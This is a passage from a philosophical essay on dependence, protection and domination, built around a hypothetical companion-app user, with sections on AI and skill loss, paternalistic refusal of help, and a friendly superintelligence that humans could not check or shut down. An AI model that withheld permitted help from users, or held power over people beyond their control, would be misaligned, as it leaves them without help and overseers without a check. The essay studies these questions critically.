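On the vulnerability model, the loop also increases what the helper owes. The worse Mara writes on her own, the more she would suffer if the app failed her, and the stronger Firm B's duty becomes. The firm also gains standing in her life, since it can truthfully say that she needs it and that it could help her better if it knew more about her. Each message the app writes may be a kindness, and if the firm judged the app one reply at a time, it might never find a reply that harmed her.

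People who receive help can also have reasons to go on needing it. *Re-moralising 'vulnerability'* (Brown, 2012) describes how British officials give people they consider vulnerable priority for social housing. Researchers have found that women often do better under this system because they are more willing to defer to officials and accept dependence. A homeless woman who shows how well she is coping may therefore lose her priority.

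### Reducing the need for help

A lifeguard who rescues the same boy from a lake every week is doing his duty, but somebody should also teach the boy to swim. Goodin can agree, since he thinks we should eliminate morally unacceptable dependencies. In the collection by Mackenzie and colleagues, Catriona Mackenzie quotes his remark that no dependency is "wholly natural", because social arrangements help to create or sustain every dependency. A principle about preventing harm supports swimming lessons because they would protect the boy on days when the lifeguard is ill.

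But if the lifeguard were never ill and never missed a swimmer, lessons would prevent no drownings, and it is hard to see why Goodin's principle would require them. Mackenzie can explain why the boy should still learn, since she wants protection to foster a person's autonomy whenever possible. She uses "autonomy" to mean both the capacity to lead a self-determining life and the status of being recognised by others as able to lead one. People develop and use this capacity only with other people's support, so she doesn't equate autonomy with self-sufficiency.

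Protection without this aim can leave people worse off. In 2007 an inquiry reported on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory. According to Rogers and colleagues, it partly attributed the abuse to poor access to police and health services and a long history of dispossession and paternalistic intervention. It recommended developing people's social capabilities as well as protecting children. The federal government instead launched an emergency intervention that Mackenzie calls coercive, and Rogers and colleagues think it made these communities vulnerable in new ways. They also think such measures work best when the people they are meant to help take part.

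The philosopher Sara Ruddick includes a similar aim in her account of mothers' work, *Maternal Thinking* (1989). She thinks mothers have to keep a child alive, foster the child's emotional and intellectual growth, and train the child to be someone others can accept. Safety and growth often conflict. A mother who carries her toddler up every flight of stairs keeps him safe, but one day he will have to climb stairs without her. If she does her work well, he will need her less at ten than he did at two.

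The implications for adults are less clear. Children have to grow up even if they don't want to, but Mara is already an adult and may have more important things to do than practise writing to her manager.

### Care as control

Disabled people have long experience of helpers who make decisions for them. Kittay quotes the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People, which complained that seeing disabled people as needing to be "looked after" had turned many of them into passive recipients of professional services. The council added that creating dependency might be good for service providers' careers but was bad for disabled people. Michael Oliver, a writer on disability, argued that economic, political and social forces create this dependency, not the limits of disabled people's bodies. For example, a woman who uses a wheelchair may need someone to shop for her only because the shop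 has steps.

Judy Heumann, one of the founders of the Independent Living Movement, defined independence as being able to make one's own decisions, not as doing things without physical help. By her definition, a man who can't dress himself is independent if he decides when to get up and what to wear, however much help he needs.

In 1996 disabled people in Britain won the right to direct payments, which let them arrange some of their own services. According to Brown, the government later changed its plans for the scheme because it thought "vulnerable" disabled people couldn't make these choices. It thus used a word meant to secure people's protection as a reason to take a decision away from them.

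Kittay accepts much of this criticism but worries about whom it leaves out. No ramp or anti-discrimination law could make her daughter Sesha self-supporting, and Sesha's severe intellectual disability puts Heumann's kind of independence out of her reach too. If dignity requires independence, Sesha can't have a dignified life. Kittay is also concerned about the assistants who do the washing and dressing, because a man can't take pride in his independence while treating the person who makes it possible as a tool.

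Kittay concludes that some dependence is permanent and isn't anybody's failure. In her view, people without disabilities are "temporarily abled". She cites Gilligan's finding that some high-school girls thought of dependence as the opposite of independence, while others thought of it as the opposite of isolation. At 40, Kittay's daughter Sesha could still grow, although she would always depend on others completely, so helping someone develop doesn't have to mean reducing the help they need.

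Oliver and Kittay disagree less than they seem to, because Oliver objected to dependence that society could remove, while Kittay defends people whose dependence nobody can remove. A helper needs some way to tell which kind of dependence she is dealing with.

### When independence is the right aim

These arguments suggest asking whether the person can gain or regain the ability and whether she wants it. Kittay shows why the first question matters, and the disability movement shows why the second does. It also matters how much time and effort practice would take, since she could spend them on another skill, and how reliable the help is, since that determines how often she will have to manage alone.

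| Person and task | Can the person have the ability? | Does the person want it? | Cost of practice | If the help fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks AI for algebra answers | Yes | Yes, to pass an exam | A few hours a week | She fails the exam |
| A man with severe dyslexia dictates his letters | Only in part | No | Many hours for little gain | He phones instead |
| A doctor uses AI to look for growths in the bowel | She already has it | Perhaps | Some examinations without AI | She may miss a cancer |
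| Mara asks how to answer her friends | Yes | She hasn't said | A few awkward replies | She has to answer them alone |

The student should practise, but no one should pressure the man with dyslexia to do so. The doctor's wishes matter less than the student's or the man's, because her patients bear the risk. Mara's case depends mostly on what she wants, which nobody has asked her.

Whether it is worth practicing a skill that an AI system has taken over depends partly on how often the system fails. Suppose a shopkeeper lets an AI system do her accounts, and each failure takes her ten hours to deal with because she has forgotten how to do them herself. If the system fails on two days a year, she loses 20 hours a year. Practicing for half an hour a month would take only six hours a year, so it is worth doing if it prevents most of that loss. If the system fails once in ten years, she loses an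 average of one hour a year, which is less than the practice would take, so she might as well let the skill go. This rough calculation leaves out that she may still want to understand her own business.

### Experiments on skill

Researchers have begun to test whether help from AI weakens people's abilities. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school students one of two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor used material from teachers and gave hints instead of simply providing the answer. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the experiment took place in Turkey, and a third group practised with only traditional resources such as textbooks.

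An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes a study of nearly a thousand students, in sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum in three grades. In practice sessions, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the researchers took the tutors away, the students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but they also lost the advantage they had shown in practice.

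Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base's answers were sometimes wrong and that students copied them anyway. Some of the harm may have come from these wrong answers. A more accurate model would give fewer of them, but students who copied its correct answers still wouldn't get much practice.

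Adults can have the same problem when they learn something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Engineers who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster. Those who used the AI to understand the code tended to do about as well as engineers without it, while those who had it do the work tended to score lower. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the ones who had it do the work may have been less interested in learning.

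The same overview describes other trials from 2026, with 1,222 participants in total. In these trials, AI help improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average student in a typical class of 100 from about 50th place to about 66th. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

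Not every trial has found harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI during a study session did better on a later test without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up to about 39th place in a group of 100, and most of it remained a week later. Students who had asked the AI to explain ideas gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Some students broke the rules on the first test. Excluding those caught by proctors reduced the gain to 0.24, and excluding those who admitted it reduced the gain to 0.15.

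All these trials tested people who were learning. There is less evidence for the loss of skills people already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

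If AI caused the whole decline, then in six of every hundred patients, doctors missed a growth they would previously have found. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Adjusting for other measured differences didn't remove the decline. Even though the cause is uncertain, a hospital would be sensible to have its doctors do some examinations without AI and track the results.

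Two other studies show why results about ordinary use are hard to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study associates with AI use was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. The study attributes this difference to the competitions admitting people who use AI alongside practice and screening out those who use it instead of practice.

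The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is the best evidence that a firm can influence which of these happens, because the researchers decided who used which tool. None of these studies tested anything like Mara's habit of asking what to say to her friends. Judgement about friends might fade with disuse, as algebra does, or it might improve with an adviser that explains its reasons.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about reliance

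Anthropic's constitution says that Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can provide the code. If they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it wants them to have other good sources of support.

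OpenAI's Model Spec focuses on isolation. It says the company's models should support people's connections to the wider world, even when someone sees the model as a companion, and it discourages language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's standard fits the disability movement's view that the person should decide. It also gives the right result for the man with dyslexia, since he would endorse his reliance after any amount of reflection. But people need accurate information to reflect well, and they may not have it. PsyPost reports that students in the maths experiment were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the logic-puzzle study, people performed better with AI than they later could alone, so they could easily have overestimated their own skill. Mara may sincerely endorse an arrangement because she hasn't noticed what she is losing. A firm could help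 her notice, for instance by suggesting that she write one message a month alone and compare it with an old one.

### Balancing Mara's relationship with the app

Emerson described four ways an unequal relationship can become more balanced. Firm B could build each into the app or its business.

| Change in the relationship | What Firm B could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mara wants less from the firm | Have the app ask what she thinks before it gives its view | She finds the questions tiresome |
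| Mara has more alternatives | Let her take her history elsewhere, and have the app help her contact friends | She has no friends nearby |
| The firm wants more from Mara | Make part of the fee depend on whether she still thinks the advice was good six months later | The firm learns to please her |
| The firm has fewer alternatives | Recognise a users' association whose members could all leave together | Few users join |

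In the invented scores used earlier, Mara's want was 9 and the availability of advice elsewhere was 3, so her dependence was 3. If the app's questions gave her enough confidence to lower her want to 6, and a portable history raised availability to 6, her dependence would fall to 1. The firm's power advantage over her would fall from 2.9 to 0.9, even if she still used the app every day.

If Mara came to mind the firm's demands less, which Emerson calls cost reduction, these scores wouldn't change. In his example, an unpopular young woman badly wants to go out with a man, and he uses this to press her for sex. He keeps his power over her if she revises her moral views, but loses it if she takes up a career and stops caring about dating. An app that taught Mara to feel relaxed about relying on it would only reduce her costs in Emerson's sense.

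Namvarpour and colleagues recommend several similar features for companion apps, including memory that users control, data they can take with them, and technical and emotional support for leaving. A firm might resist these features because they make it easier for customers to leave, which gives Lange one reason to want different staff to handle subscriptions and advice. Making the app worse could also reduce dependence, but it would take away help that people need.

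### Whether refusing help is paternalistic

Suppose Mara asks how to reply to a friend, and the app says she should try writing the reply herself first. She is an adult who pays for advice, and she might reasonably answer that she didn't ask for a lesson. Refusing her for her own good looks like *paternalism*, which means overriding a person's choice because you think you know better than they do what is good for them.

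GPT Tutor is a poor precedent here. It withheld answers from schoolchildren, who were there to learn maths and whose teachers are entitled to set them exercises. Firm B has no such authority over Mara. If she had been getting direct answers for a year, suddenly switching her to hints would also raise the problem Lange sees when a firm replaces users' choices with its idea of how they should use a product.

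The evidence that people misjudge their own learning is a good reason to tell Mara what she might be losing, so that she can decide for herself. It doesn't justify refusal either. Kittay remarks that if we treat autonomy as the norm for all human dealings, paternalism seems to be the only alternative, and she thinks respectful cooperation is better. If Mara asked a good friend for help, the friend might say, "What would you like to tell her?" and then help her write it. If Mara said she was too tired to think about it, the friend would suggest something.

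The app could do the same. It could ask a question by default, give a straight answer when Mara wants one, and let her turn the questions off. This would still influence her, but so would instant answers, and the firm has to choose some default.

The app has a stronger case for refusing to help when Mara has asked it to refuse. Suppose that in January she tells the app to make her attempt every message before it helps, and one night in March she wants to skip the attempt. Whatever the app does, it goes against something she chose. It could remind her of her decision in January and then let her change her mind, since the stakes of one message are low. A hospital can be stricter with its doctors, because any loss of skill affects their patients.

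The app also can't always tell why someone wants help. Two people may ask for help with a letter to the council, one because he is in a hurry and the other because his dyslexia makes writing miserable. Telling both to try first might teach the man in a hurry something, but it would put the other through a struggle he had found a way to avoid. The app would do better to ask each of them whether he wants to write the letter himself or just have it written.

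## The republican objection to benevolent protection

Suppose Firm B treats Mara perfectly. It keeps her confidences, gives her plenty of notice of any change, and would sooner lose money than take advantage of her. But its managers could abandon all this next month, and she could do little about it. A *republican* philosopher would say this makes her unfree now, even if the managers never change their minds.

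The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces republicanism to Roman law, which divided people into free citizens and slaves, and explains that modern republicans understand freedom as having no master. They can agree that powerful people ought to protect those who depend on them, but they object that this duty leaves the power in place. If a woman is safe only because someone stronger chooses to respect his duty to her, she is still subject to his will. Republicans see something wrong in this before any harm occurs, whereas on the vulnerability model he wrongs her when he fails to prevent harm.

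### The kindly master

The encyclopedia gives the example of slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, they would be fairly free, and a slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side would become freer every year. Republicans find that absurd because, although the slave is better off, his master may still whip him tomorrow. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

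Suppose the master accepts Goodin's argument. He feeds his slaves well, calls a doctor when they are ill and never hits anybody. They suffer much less, but he can still sell them, and they have to hope he doesn't change his mind. Goodin would also object to this arrangement, because he wants to eliminate unacceptable dependencies as well as protect people. The example therefore counts against a protective duty on its own, not against Goodin's whole view.

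Philip Pettit gives the best-known account of what is wrong with the master's position. In his 1997 book on republicanism, he held that one person *dominates* another to the extent that he can interfere on an arbitrary basis in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that a dominator can interfere largely at his own discretion, with little difficulty or danger to himself. He compares a choice to a set of doors. Even with every door open, the person choosing isn't free if a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked. Even a kind husband is in the doorkeeper's position if the law gives him powers that his wife lacks, and so is a kind company if it may dismiss its workers at will.

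Pettit counts three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, penalizing it, or misleading the person about it. Firm B could close Mara's account, charge extra for conversations after midnight, or mislead her. Misleading her is the most worrying, because the app is her adviser. If it kept telling her that her sister's messages sounded cold, she might stop ringing her sister, and the firm would have interfered in a part of her life that has nothing to do with the app.

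In this case, the firm is the party that could dominate users. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans tend to hold that only agents can dominate, and that an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. If the app can't do that, then on this view it can't dominate users itself, but the firm could use it to dominate them.

Frank Lovett, another republican, argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has more power than they do and can use it arbitrarily. Including dependence helps to distinguish Mara from Leo, who asks the same app for film recommendations. Firm B can close Leo's account as easily as Mara's, but he would readily use something else.

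### Goodin's conditions for exploitation

Goodin worried about something close to domination. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, quotes his claim that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation". Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, reports that for Goodin, one person can exploit another's vulnerability if and only if three conditions hold:

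- She needs something in order to flourish.
- She can get it only from him.
- He can withhold it at his discretion.

The power between them must also be unequal. If one villager owns the only well and another owns the only oven, each meets Goodin's three conditions with respect to the other, but neither can push the other around for long. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, describes the similar idea that a credible threat to retaliate can limit the other side's power. Mara, by contrast, can threaten only to cancel one subscription.

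Whether Mara meets the conditions depends on what she is getting from the app.

| What Mara gets | Unequal power? | A vital need? | No other source? | Can Firm B withhold it at will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with messages to her manager | Yes | No | No, a friend could help | Yes |
| Someone to answer her at 3 a.m. | Yes | Yes, on a bad night | No, but she may never ring a helpline | Less easily where a law requires a crisis response |
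| Secrecy for a year of confidences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less easily if a court would enforce its promise of privacy |

Firm B can't really exploit Mara over her work messages, but it has much more power over her through her secrets, because nobody else can keep them safe on its servers. The 3 a.m. case suggests that "no other source" is too strict if taken literally. A helpline that Mara can't bring herself to ring gives her little protection from the firm, so a better test is whether she has another source she would realistically use.

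Pettit's definition covers more cases than Goodin's conditions because it doesn't require a vital need. On Pettit's view, the firm has some power over Mara even when it helps with her work messages. That may be true, but this power matters much less than the firm's power over her secrets, and Goodin's conditions are useful for deciding which power to limit first.

Vrousalis doubts that exploitation requires discretion, since someone might be forced to exploit another. Suppose Firm B's lender threatened to close the firm unless it tripled fees for its loneliest users. The firm would have little choice, but it would still be exploiting them. Limiting the firm's discretion therefore won't help Mara much if somebody else can tell the firm what to do.

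### Duties that somebody can enforce

Cockburn explains that Goodin saw welfare rights, which take away officials' discretion, as a protection against exploitation. If an official stops a man's disability payment because he was rude to her, he can appeal.

This suggests a good reply to the republican objection. A protective duty makes power less arbitrary if someone other than the protector can enforce it. If Mara could take Firm B to court for closing her account without notice, the firm could no longer do so without difficulty or danger, so it would dominate her less on Pettit's own definition. A purely moral duty doesn't have this effect, and neither does a policy that the firm wrote and can rewrite.

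Republicans disagree about what kind of control keeps power from being arbitrary. According to the encyclopedia, Lovett thinks it is enough that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control the power. Others, including Pettit, think the people subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly. Suppose Firm B obeys a strict law passed in another country, where Mara can't vote. Lovett might not consider the firm's power arbitrary. On the more democratic view, she is a bit like the subjects of a mild colonial power in another of the encyclopedia's examples, who are unfree because they have no say in what it does. Lovett's standard seems more practical for a firm with users in fifty countries, but Mara could do nothing if the foreign legislature repealed the law.

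Rules can also be bad for people without being arbitrary. The encyclopedia gives the example of a hypothetical community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always by known procedures. Nobody there is subject to another person's whims, but few people would want to join. A law that required every companion app to switch off at ten each evening would limit Firm B's discretion but leave Mara alone at 3 a.m.

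Other critics, among whom the encyclopedia lists Goodin, suspect that freedom from domination is just security against interference. They might ask what slaves would have to complain about if we could be certain that their master would never interfere. The encyclopedia's answer is that there is more than one way to become secure, and that republicans want "not to make our master a better person" but to make him less of a master.

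Republicans and their critics will usually agree about what to do with companies, because a company's goodwill rarely lasts as long as a person's. Suppose Firm B's founder would never mistreat a user, but there is a 10% chance each year that she will sell the company, and half of the likely buyers would exploit its users. Mara's risk of being exploited is then 5% in the first year and about 20% over five years. Even a critic who cares only about interference should therefore want a law that binds the next owner as well as the founder.

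### Care and children

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman argues that care always involves some unequal power. A man who needs help to bathe, for example, has to let somebody hold him above the water. If all unequal power counts as domination, republicans seem to be objecting to care itself.

The encyclopedia's answer is that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if one part of it is bad. Parents once had almost unlimited legal power over their children, and giving children rights reduced that power without destroying families. So one can value what parents do for their children while wanting to reduce parents' arbitrary power.

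Vrousalis, by contrast, thinks power over someone isn't enough for domination, "as any parent or lover knows". The stronger party must also use that power disrespectfully, though not necessarily by force. A playground bully takes advantage of his strength when other children hand over their sweets before he has touched them. Vrousalis could say that the kindly master still dominates because owning people is disrespectful however well one treats them. But selling someone a subscription isn't disrespectful, so on his view a scrupulous Firm B might not dominate Mara. A republican would reply that she can't tell whether the firm is scrupulous.

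The philosopher Anca Gheaus accepts that parents dominate their children and asks how much of this domination is necessary. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reports her argument that we couldn't remove the possibility of parents misusing their power without sacrificing children's more important interest in care and intimacy. For example, an inspector in every home who could overrule parents would make them less powerful, but few children would be better off. Gheaus concludes that parents should adopt the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" they can.

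Mara isn't a child, and Firm B has a weaker excuse than a parent for any power it doesn't need. The man's carer has to hold him in the bath but doesn't need to keep his bank card. Similarly, the app has to remember what Mara has said and have some freedom in how it answers, or it would be useless to her. But the firm could give up the power to close her account without a reason, or to use her confidences in its advertising, and she would get the same advice.

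### A friendly superintelligence

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's ideas to a far more powerful protector, a hypothetical *superintelligence* that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every field. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to ensure that a superintelligence would be friendly to us. Sparrow thinks that even if they succeeded, we would be unfree, just as pets are even when their owners are kind.

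Sparrow's argument depends on whether we could resist a superintelligence. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it has to justify what it does and they can stop it when they aren't convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. But writers on superintelligence expect that it would outwit any attempt to limit its power. A friendly one might ask what we wanted before it acted, but it would still decide whether to listen. Sparrow allows that we might stay free if its design made it incapable of acting against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build it that way, and points out that fixing its motives permanently would also make permanent any mistake it had made about our interests. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should think again about whether to pursue AI research at all.

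Luck replies that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could also interfere in our lives, and we couldn't remove him. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent humanity that sets out to destroy or subjugate every other civilisation in the galaxy, until its friendly AI intervenes. Luck thinks we should prefer that AI to one that could never act against our interests. He says we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving something able to interfere when interfering is right.

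The comparison won't persuade someone who doesn't want an all-powerful God. The galactic example is stronger, but it is about stopping people from killing others, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to want an AI that could overrule Mara about whether to see her friends. Luck accepts that his AI would dominate us and argues only that this might be worth it. His position and Sparrow's are closer than their titles suggest. Sparrow admits that domination might be worth it in some circumstances, and Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

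One can also question the premise that nobody could check a superintelligence. Perhaps people could keep the means to shut it down, or build several systems that restrained one another, although with several systems we might be safe only while none dominated the others. If a check like these worked, it wouldn't follow that we would be pets. Sparrow mostly takes the premise from the writers he is criticising, so his argument shows what follows from their view and leaves open whether they are right.

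Mara is in a much better position than Sparrow's pets, because courts can fine Firm B and she can leave it. But Sparrow suspects that people overlook the problem of friendly masters partly because organisations that fund research on friendly AI already have vast power over their users, a concern that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

### Watching people in order to protect them

A duty to detect harm can increase this power. Firm B can notice that Mara is becoming dependent or suicidal only by examining what she writes and comparing it with what she wrote months ago.

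An example from Vrousalis helps explain the change. Some people are stuck at different depths in a pit where there are occasional mudslides. At first, each person's danger depends only on how deep he is. Then someone near the top gets a rope, and the people below are at his mercy because he decides whether to throw it. Once Firm B can recognise despair in Mara's messages, it is like the man with the rope. This is good for her, since the firm can now help, but her safety depends more than before on what the firm decides.

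The firm could also use what it finds for other purposes. Suppose its safety team lists the 10,000 most dependent of its million users. These users are also the least likely to leave if the price goes up. Charging each of them an extra £10 a month would make the firm up to £100,000 a month from a list it drew up to protect them. Fiduciary loyalty would forbid this, but Mara has no way to check whether the firm is loyal. Fraser and colleagues warn that companies' growing control over intimacy also gives them opportunities to exert control through it. They consider their proposed duty of care only a first step towards limiting this power.

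Monitoring may change how Mara behaves even if the firm never misuses it. If she knows that a gloomy message could lead to a call to her sister, she may learn to sound cheerful, much as the slave learns to manage his master's moods. By Pettit's "eyeball test," people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. If Mara doesn't dare complain about the price because the firm holds her secrets, she fails the test. Learning to sound cheerful would also defeat the purpose of the monitoring, since the firm would see fewer signs that she was in trouble.

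The firm can still look, but one of Pettit's examples, which the encyclopedia retells, suggests a better arrangement. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her out of the cupboard tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions. Similarly, Mara could decide what the app looks for and whom it tells, and could cancel the arrangement with a day's notice.

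Not everyone will set this up, and the people in most danger may be the least likely to. For them, the firm could run a limited check by default, looking only for signs of serious danger, showing the result to the user first where that is safe, and deleting it soon after. A rule against using the results for pricing, advertising or product design would remove much of the firm's extra power, provided someone outside the firm could check compliance.

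### Making the firm less of a master

The encyclopedia gives two ways to lessen a master's domination: reduce his arbitrary power, or reduce other people's dependence on him. Contestable decisions and outside control would make Firm B's power over Mara less arbitrary. Low exit costs and portable data would make her less dependent on the firm.

*Exit costs* set a limit on how badly the firm can treat her before she leaves. Suppose leaving would cost Mara the equivalent of £300, counting the time, the upset and the weeks of worse advice while she got used to a replacement. Over the next year, Firm B could raise her fee by nearly £25 a month and she would still be better off staying. If cancelling were simple and the firm had to keep her account open while she tried a competitor, leaving might cost her only £60, which would limit the increase to less than £5 a month. The firm would still have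 some power over her, and losing one customer would matter little to it.

Exit also requires an alternative. Republicans favour public provision of basic needs so that nobody has to submit to an employer or a charity to eat, and a free counselling service could do something similar for Mara. She would still be dependent. Cockburn recalls the political theorist Carole Pateman's point that many women had to choose between depending on their families and depending on the welfare state. But it can be better to depend on a service that can't turn her away.

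*Portable data* would make it even easier for her to leave, though she would still lose the adviser she is used to. Unless Firm B also had to delete its records, it could leak her secrets years after she left. The next firm would have a copy too, so she would depend on the goodwill of two companies to keep them private.

*Contestable decisions* would help while she stays. The encyclopedia describes three conditions that republicans set for governments. Officials must give reasons that people can debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial forum must hear the objections. If Firm B flagged Mara as a danger to herself and restricted her account, these conditions would entitle her to an explanation and an appeal to someone who didn't work for the firm. The appeal should be free and simple, and a relative or advocate should be able to bring it for her if she is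 too unwell. But the appeal would come after the decision, so if the app had cut her off at 3 a.m., winning a week later wouldn't give her anyone to talk to that night.

*Outside control* can stop some decisions before they affect Mara. An independent body could inspect the firm's monitoring, ban the price rise for dependent users, and require three months' notice before the app closed. It could also find patterns that no single user would notice, such as a version of the app that subtly discouraged people from ringing their families. Outside control would do less to limit the power that comes from giving advice, because Mara would still be inclined to believe what the app told her about her sister, however closely a regulator watched.

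The regulator would also gain power over Mara if it could read her conversations. Pettit raises the old problem that a state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is strong enough to dominate them. The regulator could do most of its work with test accounts and anonymous records. If it needed to read what Mara had written, it should have to give its reasons to a court, where she should be able to challenge them.
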